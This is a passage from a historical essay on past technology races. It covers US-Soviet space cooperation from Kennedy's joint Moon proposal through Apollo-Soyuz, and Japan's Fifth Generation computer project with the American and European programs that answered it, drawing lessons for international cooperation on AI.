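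Soviet diplomats were polite about the speech. Smith (1963), in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*, reported that Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko called it "very good." The Soviet government made no official comment on the Moon proposal.

Congress reacted more strongly. Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on crewed flight, wrote to ask whether the country was abandoning its goal. Kennedy answered that the Moon program and the offers to cooperate supported each other, because only a strong country could make such offers without seeming weak. Teague told his staff, "I'd just as soon attempt to cooperate with any rattlesnake in Texas." The House panel that handled NASA's funding came within one vote of cutting the agency's budget from the $5.7 billion Kennedy had requested to $4.2 billion. Congress settled on about $5.2 billion and in December barred NASA from spending any of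 it on taking part in a crewed lunar landing with any other country unless Congress consented. Congress repeated the restriction for fiscal years 1965 and 1966, although Johnson called it "unnecessary and undesirable."

A race narrative had led to a legal bar, but a narrow one. NASA could still negotiate, exchange data and plan robotic missions with Moscow, whereas a later law limits the agency's contact with China. The bar also blocked a project that the Soviet Union had not accepted and whose main purposes were political. The episode is therefore a weak example of crowding out as applied to safety work, but a good example of how quickly legislators may act when a president tries to turn a race they have funded into a partnership.

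### The instruction of November 1963

Kennedy was still pursuing cooperation ten days before his assassination. On November 12, he signed *NSAM 271, Cooperation with the USSR on Outer Space Matters* (1963, JFK Library), which put Webb in charge of preparing a program of cooperation with the Soviet Union, including lunar landings. This led to NASA's January 1964 report to Johnson.

The report's planners wanted to start with exchanges that would expose bad faith while the United States had little to lose. The Soviet Academy would first catch up on its existing promises. Next, the two sides would exchange data from past crewed flights, some of which the Americans could check against independent sources. They would then describe their lunar programs in outline. After that, they would compare detailed plans and look for duplicated work they could divide between them. The planners judged that serious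 security questions would not arise before this stage. They also ruled out any project that would leave the United States dependent on Soviet performance.

The planners also explained why rivals might find it hard to trade information about the lunar surface. If one country was well ahead, it would get the information first and have no use for what the other could offer. If the two were level, an unexpected finding about the surface might decide who landed first, so whichever country had it would want to keep it secret. Sharing warnings of solar radiation was more promising, since both sides would need them for as long as they flew crews, but the planners still expected Soviet scientists to withhold details of their instruments.

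Johnson endorsed the approach and gave the Soviet Union until May to show its intentions. That year Dryden and Blagonravov added an agreement on space biology and medicine. But Webb advised Johnson that the Soviets were not ready for anything more ambitious.

### Was Khrushchev about to accept?

The claim that Khrushchev was ready to accept Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon mission comes almost entirely from his son Sergei, a rocket engineer. In *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer* (Sietzen 1997), Sergei says that his father at first sided with the generals, who feared that the Americans would learn about Soviet missiles. He changed his mind in early November 1963 because he had concluded that the Americans would get the information anyway and that the Soviet Union might obtain better technology in return. He also hoped to shrink the army and move weapons designers to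 civilian work. After Kennedy's death he dropped the idea, partly because he did not know Johnson.

Sergei also gave a different account. UAWire's *Khrushchev's son* reports that Sergei, at 82, said his father refused because the Americans would have discovered how weak the Soviet program was. The two accounts are compatible if the later one describes only the initial refusal, but the dispute is over whether Khrushchev then changed his mind. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025) reports that father and son agreed a joint project would save money and protect Soviet prestige. This is a plausible motive, but it does not amount to a decision to cooperate.

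Khrushchev's public statements don't show whether he had decided to accept Kennedy's proposal for a joint Moon mission. In late October he announced that the Soviet Union had no current plans to send cosmonauts to the Moon and wished the Americans success, according to Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev*. Days later he chided American reporters for concluding that he had given up. Asif Siddiqi, a historian of the Soviet program, told The Space Review that partly declassified files in Moscow may hold a record of the discussions. The evidence so far supports only the claim that Khrushchev considered accepting. He would still have had to overcome opposition from the Strategic Rocket Forces, and Kennedy would have needed support from Congress.

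### The race that began in 1964

Khrushchev seems to have been telling the truth in October 1963. The Soviet Union was building launch facilities for a giant rocket, the N-1, without a clear plan for using it, and its leaders doubted that the Americans were serious about landing on the Moon. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer behind Sputnik, had engineers studying a crewed landing, but the government had not approved one.

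In the first half of 1964, NASA launched a Saturn rocket that could lift more than any Soviet one, and then another carrying a mock-up of the Apollo capsule. Korolev then made a Moon landing his priority. One of his engineers told Siddiqi that the second launch might have prompted this, though Siddiqi considers the reason unclear. Korolev presented the plan to Khrushchev on July 17, with an estimated cost of about $4 billion, and the government adopted it by decree on August 3. Kennedy had warned that reports of a Soviet withdrawal from the Moon race might be wrong within a year, and the decree contradicted them within thirteen months.

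The two countries were therefore not yet racing to land on the Moon in 1961. Both wanted spectacular firsts, and the Soviet Union was winning most of them, but for more than three years only the United States had a program to put a person on the lunar surface. If Korolev's engineer was right, the American program was justified by Soviet competition that it then helped create. Even then, the Soviet effort was weak. In Scientific American's *The Moon Landing through Soviet Eyes*, Sergei Khrushchev says that the race was never close, because the work was divided among rival designers and Korolev wanted to assemble everything and test it all at once. Khrushchev worked for one of those rivals, which may have biased him, but the N-1 rocket's record supports his view that the program was weak, since all four of its launches, from 1969 to 1972, failed.

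The harm from misjudging the rival is less clear here than in the missile gap. Kennedy wanted a landing partly because it was far enough off for the United States to overtake the Soviet Union, which had bigger rockets, and accurate intelligence about Soviet plans might not have changed his mind. It might have changed Congress's, since in 1963 a rumor of a Soviet withdrawal contributed to cuts of hundreds of millions of dollars in NASA's budget request.

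### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

On January 27, 1967, a fire killed Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee in their Apollo spacecraft during a launch rehearsal in Florida. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than sea-level pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inward, so the crew could not pull it open against the rising pressure. NASA's review board thought an electrical arc had probably started the fire. It criticized the flammable materials in the cabin, the vulnerable wiring and the lack of a quick way out, and noted that nobody had classed the test as hazardous.

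The board did not name the race as a cause. It came closest in writing that the Apollo team, devoted to the difficult problems of space travel, had neglected "mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety." It also found that the manufacturer had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders incomplete, and that 623 more followed after delivery, which suggests the program was working to a deadline. The choice of oxygen, by contrast, dated from NASA's first crewed flights. NASA used it because a single gas at low pressure allowed a lighter spacecraft, and years of success had made the danger on the ground easy to overlook.

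Three months later, on April 24, Vladimir Komarov died when the main parachute of Soyuz 1 stuck in its container. The Soviet Union had not flown a crew for two years, during which the Americans had flown ten crews. All three uncrewed tests of the new ship had gone badly, one of them with an explosion at the launch pad. The Soviet commission traced the crash to the parachute system and published little. What historians know about political pressure for the flight comes mainly from participants' diaries and memoirs. Still, another uncrewed test was the obvious precaution, and Soviet managers probably skipped it because they were in a hurry. Haste gained neither country anything, since neither flew another crew until October 1968.

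A Soviet accident six years earlier might have warned NASA of the danger. In March 1961 Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich pressure chamber, and Soviet authorities hid his death until 1986. American laboratories had already had their own oxygen fires, so it is doubtful that one more report would have saved the Apollo crew. Yet a joint safety effort would exist to exchange just this sort of information, and the Soviet Union withheld it while Kennedy was proposing to share data on space medicine.

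### Treaties during the race

On the day of the Apollo fire, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Outer Space Treaty for signature. It bans countries from putting nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon and from claiming territory in space. It also requires astronauts to help one another in space. Governments must tell the other parties or the UN secretary-general about anything they discover in space that could endanger astronauts, which makes the treaty an early agreement to share safety warnings.

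Scott argues in *Beyond the Space Race* that the race spurred the treaty. Rivalry did make rules more urgent, but the negotiators also needed a Soviet concession. In August 1963, UN talks on space law were stuck because Moscow wanted to ban gathering intelligence from space, as The Press reported in *Space Co-operation Details Awaited* (1963). By then the Soviet Union had spy satellites too, and that autumn it dropped the demand. In his speech on the joint expedition, Kennedy accepted a Soviet proposal for talks on banning nuclear weapons from orbit, and the General Assembly called for such a ban within a month.

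The Rescue Agreement of April 1968 added details. A country where a foreign crew makes an emergency landing must do what it can to rescue them and return them promptly. It must also return a spacecraft that lands in its territory if the owner asks for it. Both treaties took effect before anyone landed on the Moon. They imposed little on the signatories, because they required almost no technical disclosure and gave nobody a right to inspect a satellite or a launch site on Earth.

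### Apollo-Soyuz

Thomas Paine, who took over NASA in 1969, wrote to the Soviet Academy that April, before the first Moon landing. Apollo Explorer says that his letters with Keldysh led by the autumn of 1970 to serious talks in Moscow on compatible equipment, a result "vastly different" from the previous twelve years. NASA's *Apollo Soyuz Test Project* notes that in May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed an agreement that included a joint flight. The flight's technical purpose was to let one country's spacecraft rescue the other's crew, which was not yet possible because an Apollo and a Soyuz could not dock or transfer crews safely.

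A Soyuz cabin held ordinary air, a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen, at sea-level pressure, 14.7 pounds per square inch (psi). In orbit, an Apollo cabin held pure oxygen at about 5 psi. A cosmonaut who moved directly from Soyuz to Apollo would have risked the bends, as a diver does by surfacing too fast, because nitrogen dissolved in the blood and tissues could form bubbles. The risk depends roughly on the nitrogen pressure in the first cabin divided by the total pressure in the second. An old diving rule puts the safe limit for this ratio at about 1.6.

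| Cabin | Total pressure (psi) | Oxygen share | Oxygen pressure (psi) | Nitrogen pressure (psi) | Nitrogen pressure ÷ Apollo's total pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo in orbit | 5.0 | 100% | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soyuz, normal | 14.7 | 21% | 3.1 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Soyuz, while docked | 10.2 | 30% | 3.1 | 7.1 | 1.4 |

The usual remedy is to breathe pure oxygen beforehand for a long time, until most of the nitrogen has left the body. Apollo Explorer says Soviet engineers suggested a better one, lowering the pressure in the Soyuz while the ships were together. The share of oxygen was raised to 30 percent so that the cosmonauts got as much as before, and the two changes cut the ratio from 2.3 to 1.4.

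The crews still needed an airlock, so NASA built a docking module, a metal cylinder with a hatch at each end. Astronauts visiting the Soyuz entered the module from the Apollo, closed the hatch behind them, and added gas until the pressure and mixture matched the Soyuz. Then they opened the other hatch. They reversed the process to return.

The ships also needed matching docking gear. On earlier craft, a probe on one ship went into a socket on the other, so two ships with probes could not dock. For the joint flight, engineers designed a ring with guide plates that could mate with a copy of itself. Either ship could take the active role, which would be useful in a rescue, and neither country had to accept the passive one. The two sides agreed on the dimensions and forces where the rings met, then each built its own version with different machinery behind the ring.

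This design limited what each side had to disclose. Engineers needed to know the other side's docking loads, radio frequencies, cabin gases and flight procedures, but not how its rockets steered or what its factories could make. Even so, the Soviet Union revealed more about its space program than it ever had before. It explained to NASA why the Soyuz 11 cabin had lost its air during the return to Earth in 1971, killing the three men aboard. It also let American astronauts visit its launch site in Central Asia. The United States had less to reveal because it had already made most of its program public.

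Some safety equipment was also useful for competition. The National Security Archive describes a CIA bulletin reporting that Soviet specialists wanted to buy American space suits. Suits might have saved the Soyuz 11 crew, who had flown without them. The CIA added that a Soviet lunar landing would require a suit of the American type.

Joint work was slow. One American group leader noted in Houston that saying something in Russian took about twice as long as in English and that "translations cannot be trusted," according to Apollo Explorer. But on July 17, 1975, the two ships docked and stayed together for nearly two days while the crews visited one another and did five joint experiments. The United States spent about $250 million on its share, roughly 1 percent of what it had spent on Apollo. The Soviet Union did not publish its costs.

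The Apollo-Soyuz flight showed that a rescue was technically possible but did not create a rescue service. NASA had used its last Apollo and flew no more crews until 1981. In 1974 it had proposed a further mission to a Soviet space station, but the Soviets said this was impossible, and NASA doubted the value of repeating the first flight.

### Did cooperation wait for the race to end?

One explanation is that the two countries could fly together only once the United States had won the Moon race. After 1969, the United States could share a flight without risking defeat, and the Soviet Union had less hope of a victory to protect. Nixon told a Soviet scientist in those years that "it doesn't matter who is first because we will share the results," but this was easier to say after winning. If this explanation is right, it is discouraging for AI, because a Moon race has an obvious end and, as Scott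 points out, AI development has no definite finish line. Governments that wait for someone to win before they cooperate may wait indefinitely.

The other explanation is détente, the general easing of relations in the early 1970s. Nixon and the Soviet leaders approved the flight at the summit where they signed the first agreements limiting strategic arms, and The Space Review says the flight was in many ways intended to be détente's most visible symbol. Politics had affected the earlier efforts too. The Cuban missile crisis delayed the 1962 agreement, and better relations after the test ban encouraged Kennedy to propose going to the Moon together.

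Apollo-Soyuz alone is not enough to show which of these accounts is right, because by 1972 the race was over and détente had begun. In other years, only one of these conditions held. In the autumn of 1963, relations were improving but the Moon program continued, and the proposal for a joint expedition failed. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, there was no Moon race but relations were hostile, and no joint flight took place. Judging by these few cases, a joint flight needed both an end to the race and better relations.

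Smaller exchanges were more durable. *Soviet Space Cooperation*, written about two years after the invasion, says joint work in space suffered badly, while the National Security Archive says it seemed unaffected. The two sources may be describing different things. The general agreement on space lapsed in 1982, after the Soviet-backed crackdown in Poland, but scientists kept exchanging biological and medical data, as they had during the Moon race.

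## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the Western response, 1981 to 1993

In 1982, many American executives and officials were more worried about Japan, an ally, than about the Soviet Union. Japanese companies had taken large shares of the markets for cars and consumer electronics. They were also winning the market for memory chips, and that competition later led to a trade dispute and to the American chip consortium Sematech. In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had brought foreign observers to Tokyo and announced a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. Within two years of the announcement, the United States and Britain had each launched a computing program larger than the Japanese one, and officials in both countries cited Japan as a reason.

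### The plan and the institute

A MITI committee had met more than a hundred times since 1979 to choose the project's goals, according to Koichi Furukawa, a research manager on the project, in Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. Engineers counted computer generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes to chips holding very large numbers of circuits, but the fifth generation would differ mainly in its purpose of drawing conclusions from stored knowledge. The committee wanted a prototype with a thousand processors working at once, making between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second. MITI was also sponsoring national projects in supercomputing and robotics, as *Introduction to the fifth generation* notes, and foreigners often confused the three.

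In 1982 MITI and the main Japanese computer manufacturers set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo. Its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about forty engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, from the manufacturers for three years at a time. According to Uchida's *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (1994), ICOT had 90 researchers by 1991, and another 500 people were working on the project at contractors.

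MITI paid about 8 billion yen for the first three years, 22 billion for the next four, 21 billion for 1989 to 1991, and 3.6 billion for a final year of evaluation and improvement. The total was about 54 billion yen, or $417 million by the conversion in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). At the start, American writers had expected the project to cost $450 million to $500 million. They were wrong about what the money would buy but roughly right about the budget, unlike the analysts who had overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

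### Logic programming

In an ordinary computer program, the programmer lists steps for the machine to carry out in order. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the machine works out which of them to combine to answer a question. ICOT started from Prolog, a logic programming language that came out of research in France and Britain. Here are two lines of Prolog:

    located(kyoto, japan).
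    located(X, asia) :- located(X, japan).

The first line gives the fact that Kyoto is in Japan, and the second gives the rule that anything in Japan is also in Asia. If a user asks whether Kyoto is in Asia, the machine finds no such fact but does find a rule whose conclusion matches the question. It substitutes Kyoto for X and looks for proof that Kyoto is in Japan, which the first line supplies. If the user instead asks what is in Asia, the same two lines produce the answer "Kyoto." Each such step is roughly one logical inference, the unit ICOT used to measure speed.

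This style of programming seemed well suited to machines with many processors. If a program had a thousand rules for deciding what is in Asia, a thousand processors could each try one. But Prolog tries rules one at a time and backs up when one fails. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT therefore designed a new language, drawing on work by researchers in Britain and Israel. Each of its rules begins with a test. When several rules pass their tests, the machine commits to one and drops the others. This made work easier to divide among processors, but the machine no longer searched automatically for every possible answer. ICOT based its main language, KL1, on Ueda's design, which Furukawa considered the project's most important invention.

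ICOT and the manufacturers then built working parallel inference machines designed to run KL1, with about a thousand processors. This was roughly the hardware ICOT had promised. Uchida reports that a theorem-proving program ran faster almost in proportion to the number of processors, and that a later version proved some open problems in algebra.

### Why the machines lost

Few customers wanted a computer built for one unusual language. Makers of ordinary processors could spread the cost of each new design over a huge number of sales, so their products improved quickly, while ICOT's special machines existed only in small numbers. KL1 software ran only on those machines, so researchers elsewhere usually could not use it.

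In 1993 ICOT released a tool that translated KL1 programs into C, a language that almost any computer could run. With it, an ordinary Digital Equipment Corporation workstation reached 3.7 million inferences per second. Furukawa's figures imply about 200,000 for a single processor in ICOT's parallel machines, so the workstation was perhaps eighteen times as fast as one of those processors. The comparison is rough because the tests may have differed, but it shows why there was little reason to keep building special hardware.

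People also still had to write the rules that gave faster machines their knowledge, and most of what people know about everyday life is hard to write down. A MITI committee concluded that the results had academic value but were too far from the market's needs for companies to sell them within a few years. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, put the economic impact so far at "probably close to zero," although he thought this was the wrong test for basic research and expected large benefits later.

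*Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, another outside assessment, attributes part of the disappointment to MITI's planning. MITI had set the project's phases, milestones and hardware goals years ahead, as if for an industrial product, although nobody could know what the researchers would discover.

### Feigenbaum and McCorduck

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University did more than anyone else to make Americans fear the project. He was a leading developer of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists such as chemists and doctors. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) reports that Feigenbaum praised the project in an invited speech at the Tokyo conference and called for more international collaboration. After returning home, he toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about the project.

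In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. They argued that knowledge was replacing material resources as the main source of national wealth, and that Japan, which had few natural resources, had to dominate the knowledge industry. They concluded that the Fifth Generation project was Japan's attempt to become "the dominant industrial power in the world," and warned that the United States might end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society." They wanted a large American project in response and called it essential to national defense.

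Even if Japan badly needed a knowledge industry, that did not mean a few dozen engineers could create one in ten years. If they did succeed, the United States would not necessarily be ruined, because it could buy or copy what Japan invented, as Japan had done with American inventions.

Feigenbaum had much to gain from an American project. The Defense Department had cut its funding for AI in the early 1970s, after researchers promised far more than they delivered. Garvey argues that Feigenbaum used the threat from Japan to raise money because promises about AI were no longer enough. Feigenbaum had also helped found two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, that sold expert-system software. He later said that the book "definitely helped sell" the Defense Department's new computing program to Congress. He may still have been sincerely alarmed when a foreign government decided to invest in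 ideas similar to his, since he had spent years on expert systems and believed they would transform the economy.

### Doubts at the time

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, visited ICOT and formed a different view. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he called the parallel machines a straightforward engineering task that would probably succeed. He was much less hopeful about shifting most computing to the intelligent use of knowledge, which would require programs with common sense. When he asked who at ICOT was working on that problem, "the answer was 'no-one.'" Solving it would take scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule, and he doubted that engineers on three-year loans to ICOT were the right people to make them.

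McCarthy also pointed out that ICOT was a tiny part of Japan's computer research, held conferences in English, and welcomed foreign visitors. He complained of "apocalyptic language" suggesting that only one country's computer industry could survive. Still, he agreed with Feigenbaum and McCorduck that expert systems would become more important and that American industry had serious weaknesses, and he joked that American universities produced as many lawyers as engineers.

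McCarthy also stood to benefit from his own advice, since he worked on common-sense reasoning in AI and wanted the government to fund proposals that researchers thought up themselves. But he had checked his opinion by going to Tokyo and asking. The exaggerated fear of the Fifth Generation project was much easier to avoid than the missile gap scare, because in 1983 an American could learn the project's main weakness by visiting its office, while the United States had needed a satellite to find out what the Soviet Union was building.

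Joseph Weizenbaum, an AI researcher at MIT, reviewed the book the same year. According to Garvey, Weizenbaum noted that the American pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had made nearly the same claims for computers in 1958. Japan was promising for the 1990s what the two had described as almost within reach 25 years earlier.

Such doubts did not end the alarm, partly because Japan was making progress in other kinds of computing. *Fifth Generation Supercomputers* (Miller, 1985) warned that Japan might "leap-frog" the American industry. It deliberately covered Japan's separate supercomputer project alongside the Fifth Generation, and concentrated on the supercomputers. Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC had entered that market. But in 1982, of the fifty American supercomputers in use worldwide, 38 were in the United States and only two were in Japan. Japan's success with fast hardware made its plans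 for intelligent machines seem more credible, although the two projects depended on different research.

### The American consortium

William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, led the companies' response. He brought together thirteen firms to form the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The firms hired Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, to run it. Clifford's *Dreaming Up the Future Computer* gives MCC's planned budget as $50 million to $100 million a year, for research on AI, software, chip design and packaging.

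Norris said the need to cooperate came "principally from the Japanese threat." He had also unsuccessfully proposed banning Japanese graduate students from American universities. IBM and AT&T did not join MCC. IBM alone sold almost as much electronic equipment as all thirteen MCC members combined, and Clifford suggests that the members may have been organizing against IBM and AT&T as much as against Japan.

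The Justice Department informally approved the MCC consortium in December 1982, before Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book came out. This conflicts with Garvey's account, which presents MCC as one of the responses that followed the book. Norris and Feigenbaum were both reacting to Japan, and Norris acted first.

The companies still feared antitrust lawsuits, since competitors who work together can also fix prices. In October 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which required courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against any harm to competition. Ventures that registered with the government also did not have to pay triple damages if they lost a lawsuit. These protections did not depend on any belief about the Fifth Generation, and companies kept using the law long after the alarm had passed.

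MCC's best-known AI project was Cyc, which began in 1984. Its staff tried to give a computer common sense by writing down everyday knowledge by hand, addressing a problem that McCarthy had found missing from ICOT's work. Cyc had not solved this problem when it became a separate company in the 1990s. MCC's members voted to dissolve the consortium in 2000.

### Strategic Computing

The largest American response came from DARPA, the Defense Department research agency created as ARPA after Sputnik. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, reports that DARPA spent more than $1 billion on its Strategic Computing program between 1983 and 1993. Japan was only part of the reason for the program. In the summer of 1981, before the Tokyo conference, a Pentagon advisory board ranked AI second among the technologies most likely to transform defense in the 1990s. But DARPA found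 it easier to win support for the program once Congress was worried about Japan.

DARPA's managers disagreed about how to organize the work. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to develop better chips, processors and software first and let applications follow. His superior, Robert Cooper, wanted to begin with military applications that Congress would understand. Congress insisted on concrete goals, and Cooper won. In October 1983 DARPA published a plan built around three applications: a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help commanders manage battles.

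Each application depended on several lines of research. The vehicle needed machine vision, the pilot's assistant needed to understand speech, and all three needed expert systems. DARPA hoped to develop a general expert system that would work in any field once someone supplied the relevant knowledge. New parallel computers would make everything fast enough. A delay in one part could therefore hold up the rest, and some parts required the kind of discoveries that McCarthy had said nobody could schedule.

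Strategic Computing never produced a general expert system. Software that worked for one task failed when engineers moved it to another. For example, a vision system built for driving was no use in a factory. Saul Amarel, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1985, had thought the general AI goals too ambitious from the start, and he redirected the program toward particular military needs. DARPA stopped mentioning Strategic Computing in its reports to Congress after 1988, and by 1990 it had dropped the original AI goals.

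*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of DARPA's Strategic Computing program, describes two of the program's problems. DARPA had planned to combine separate technologies into working systems, but they mostly did not combine ("The Failure to Connect," in the chapter on AI). The engineers building the land vehicle also had to keep preparing for public trials, which left less time for the research that would have made it work in unfamiliar places ("The Tyranny of the Demonstration," in the chapter on the vehicle).

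Other parts of the program were more useful. Salisbury reports that speech recognition and language understanding moved from the laboratory into military and commercial products. DARPA also paid for parallel computers such as the Connection Machine, and a high-performance computing program continued that work in the 1990s. Roland and Shiman devote a chapter to MOSIS, a service that let researchers share the cost of making chips by putting many of their designs on one silicon wafer.

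Most of the program's veterans told Roland and Shiman that it had made a historic contribution to computing, but they disagreed about its goals and methods. DARPA had commissioned Roland and Shiman's history and then withdrew its support. Its officials reasoned that a favorable book would look like a whitewash and an unfavorable one would help the agency's enemies.

Salisbury considers the gains small for the money. It is hard to know what else the billion dollars might have produced, but better speech recognition and cheaper chip prototypes did not require a plan for general machine intelligence. DARPA could have funded them through ordinary grants, as McCarthy preferred, if Congress had been willing to give it that much without a Japanese threat or a self-driving vehicle to justify the spending.

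### Britain and Europe

Britain's program began partly as a fight over a research budget. In September 1981, according to Keliher's thesis on British computer policy, a committee of the country's science research council planned to cut spending on microelectronics research by 25 percent over five years. Two people who stood to lose from the cut, Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC and David Thomas of a government laboratory, decided to propose a large national program instead. That same month, MITI invited Britain to send observers to Tokyo. The Japanese announcement gave Clarke and Thomas a much stronger argument for their proposal.

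A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom drew up the proposal, and the government accepted it in April 1983. Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, puts the cost at about £350 million over five years, of which the government would pay about £200 million. When a member of the House of Lords asked how much Japan was spending, the minister, Lord Trefgarne, said he had no reliable figures beyond those in Alvey's report but was sure the sum was "fairly substantial."

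Europe's program, ESPRIT, initially had even less to do with the Fifth Generation. Keliher shows that Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, conceived it in 1979 because American and Japanese companies were pulling ahead of European ones. Twelve European companies helped to design it. Garvey says that the size of DARPA's budget inspired ESPRIT, but the final proposal was ready in May 1982, more than a year before DARPA published its plan. Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* credits the Tokyo conference, which may have helped persuade governments to pay for ESPRIT but took place after Davignon had the idea.

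| Program | Period | Approximate cost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1993 | $400 million | MITI |
| MCC (United States) | from 1983 | $50–100 million a year, as planned | member companies |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–1993 | over $1 billion | Defense Department |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1984–1990 | £350 million, or about $500 million, as planned | government and companies |
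| ESPRIT (Europe) | from 1984 | $1.5 billion over five years | European Community and companies |

The Western responses cost several times as much as the Japanese project, but they covered more subjects, and some of the money would have gone to computing anyway. The deadlines and promises were the clearest overreaction. Officials who believed that Japan would have thinking machines by the early 1990s approved schedules for building their own, although the researchers best placed to judge had said this was unlikely.

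The programs had one lasting benefit in Europe. Treleaven, who evaluated the Japanese project in 1992, wrote that European companies and universities had previously had little contact, even within the same country. Afterward, governments usually funded computing through joint research done before companies began to compete over products.

### A warning about military AI

Some American computer scientists objected to the purpose of Strategic Computing more than to its cost. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group founded in California in the early 1980s, worried that computer errors might start a nuclear war. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, one of the group's founders, and two coauthors published a critique of the program in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

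DARPA's plan had suggested that a defense against nuclear missiles might have to rely almost entirely on automated systems, because people could not react in time. Ornstein and his coauthors answered that no designer could foresee everything that might happen in a war, so a program could pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody had imagined. They argued that adding AI would not remove this problem, and they opposed using it to make decisions when a mistake could be catastrophic. They also doubted that DARPA could build what it promised. Salisbury quotes them as seeing in the plan "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism, and a common if regrettable tendency to exaggerate."

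The critique had little visible effect on policy. Amarel came to share the doubts about general AI, but he responded by tying the program more closely to military uses, including some in which the machine would take primary responsibility. Congress reduced DARPA's budget by $47.5 million at the end of 1985, but as part of a general cut in military research, not out of fear of unreliable machines. DARPA soon proved unable to build the systems it wanted, as the critics had predicted, so the program never tested their more important claim, that relying on such systems would be dangerous.

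### Was the project an attack?

Garvey argues that Americans misunderstood the Fifth Generation from the beginning. It was Japan's first national computing project organized around basic research, and MITI planned no commercial products. In a later article in the *Pacific Historical Review*, Garvey calls it the first large national AI project free of military influence and corporate profit motives, and says it was open, international and aimed at public goods. If this is right, Western governments treated an offer to share research as an economic attack, and the United States responded to a civilian project with a military one.

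Much of the evidence supports him. Furukawa wrote that MITI wanted to move from catching up with foreign technology to making scientific contributions that the world could use. In *Creative Computing* (1984), Fuchi said the purpose was to develop basic technology, and that companies could look after short-term benefits themselves. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, also maintain that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness was never the goal.

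That last claim goes too far. Another article in the same issue of Creative Computing (1984) quotes Japanese planners who said the project would "provide our country with bargaining power" as well as help its computer industry. The researchers came from Japanese manufacturers and returned to them after a few years with what they had learned. Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* describes the project as an effort to overtake the American industry.

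MITI probably wanted both to publish its research and to have Japanese companies make the best use of it. Japan also wanted the respect of foreign scientists. McCarthy thought that the Japanese wanted to stop depending on imported science, partly for the sake of self-respect. Japan could satisfy this form of techno-nationalism by making discoveries and sharing them. Garvey is therefore right that the project was much less threatening than Americans believed, but he understates its national aims.

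### Invitations and answers

MITI appealed widely to research institutes abroad to take part, and observers from fifteen countries attended the 1981 conference. It wanted foreign academics but did not invite foreign companies to the conference. Keliher writes that many in the computer industry saw the offer as an attempt to exploit foreign ideas and to distract attention from Japanese trade practices such as selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices.

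This suspicion had some basis. Foreign companies did have trouble selling in Japan, and a professor who joined ICOT would have worked beside engineers from Fujitsu and Hitachi. But ICOT was also offering access to its own work, and its researchers could read what foreign academics published whether or not those academics took part.

Britain considered working with Japan but decided to run its own program. Alvey's committee had suggested cooperating on specific projects, as Lord Avebury reminded the government in April 1983. According to Hansard, Trefgarne replied that Britain might cooperate with Japan later but its current plans did not include it. He gave no reason, but he presented the program as a necessary response to "a major national initiative" by Japan. This is fairly good evidence that rivalry limited cooperation, although Britain might have preferred its own program anyway because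 it wanted to support British companies.

Researchers continued to cooperate on a smaller scale. In 1985 leaders of the Alvey program visited ICOT, and an ICOT delegation made a return visit to Britain that October, according to Hansard (1985). ICOT took some of its most important ideas from foreign research. Its *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) lists 21 foreign participants for the workshop it held in June 1992 to evaluate the project. Seven were from the United States, including officials and scientists from the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and Argonne National Laboratory. American and Japanese scientists thus worked together despite the alarm, even while their governments paid for competing programs.

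That month Japan also released the project's software for free. ICOT (1992) listed 71 programs that anyone could use, change and pass on. By the end of 1994, more than 2,100 people had copied over 12,000 files. But 55 of the programs were in languages designed for ICOT's special machines, and ordinary workstations could at first run only some of them, often slowly.

The release is weak evidence about what MITI intended in 1981. By 1992 Japanese companies did not want the technology, so they lost little when it was given away. A *New York Times* story from that June, reprinted in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, contrasted the giveaway with the fear the project caused when it began. Fuchi told the newspaper that critics had once called the project too reckless and now complained that it had failed to achieve "such grand goals." ICOT's English-language conferences and its early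 welcome to foreign visitors are better evidence of openness, because they date from years when many people still expected the project to succeed.

### What was not on offer

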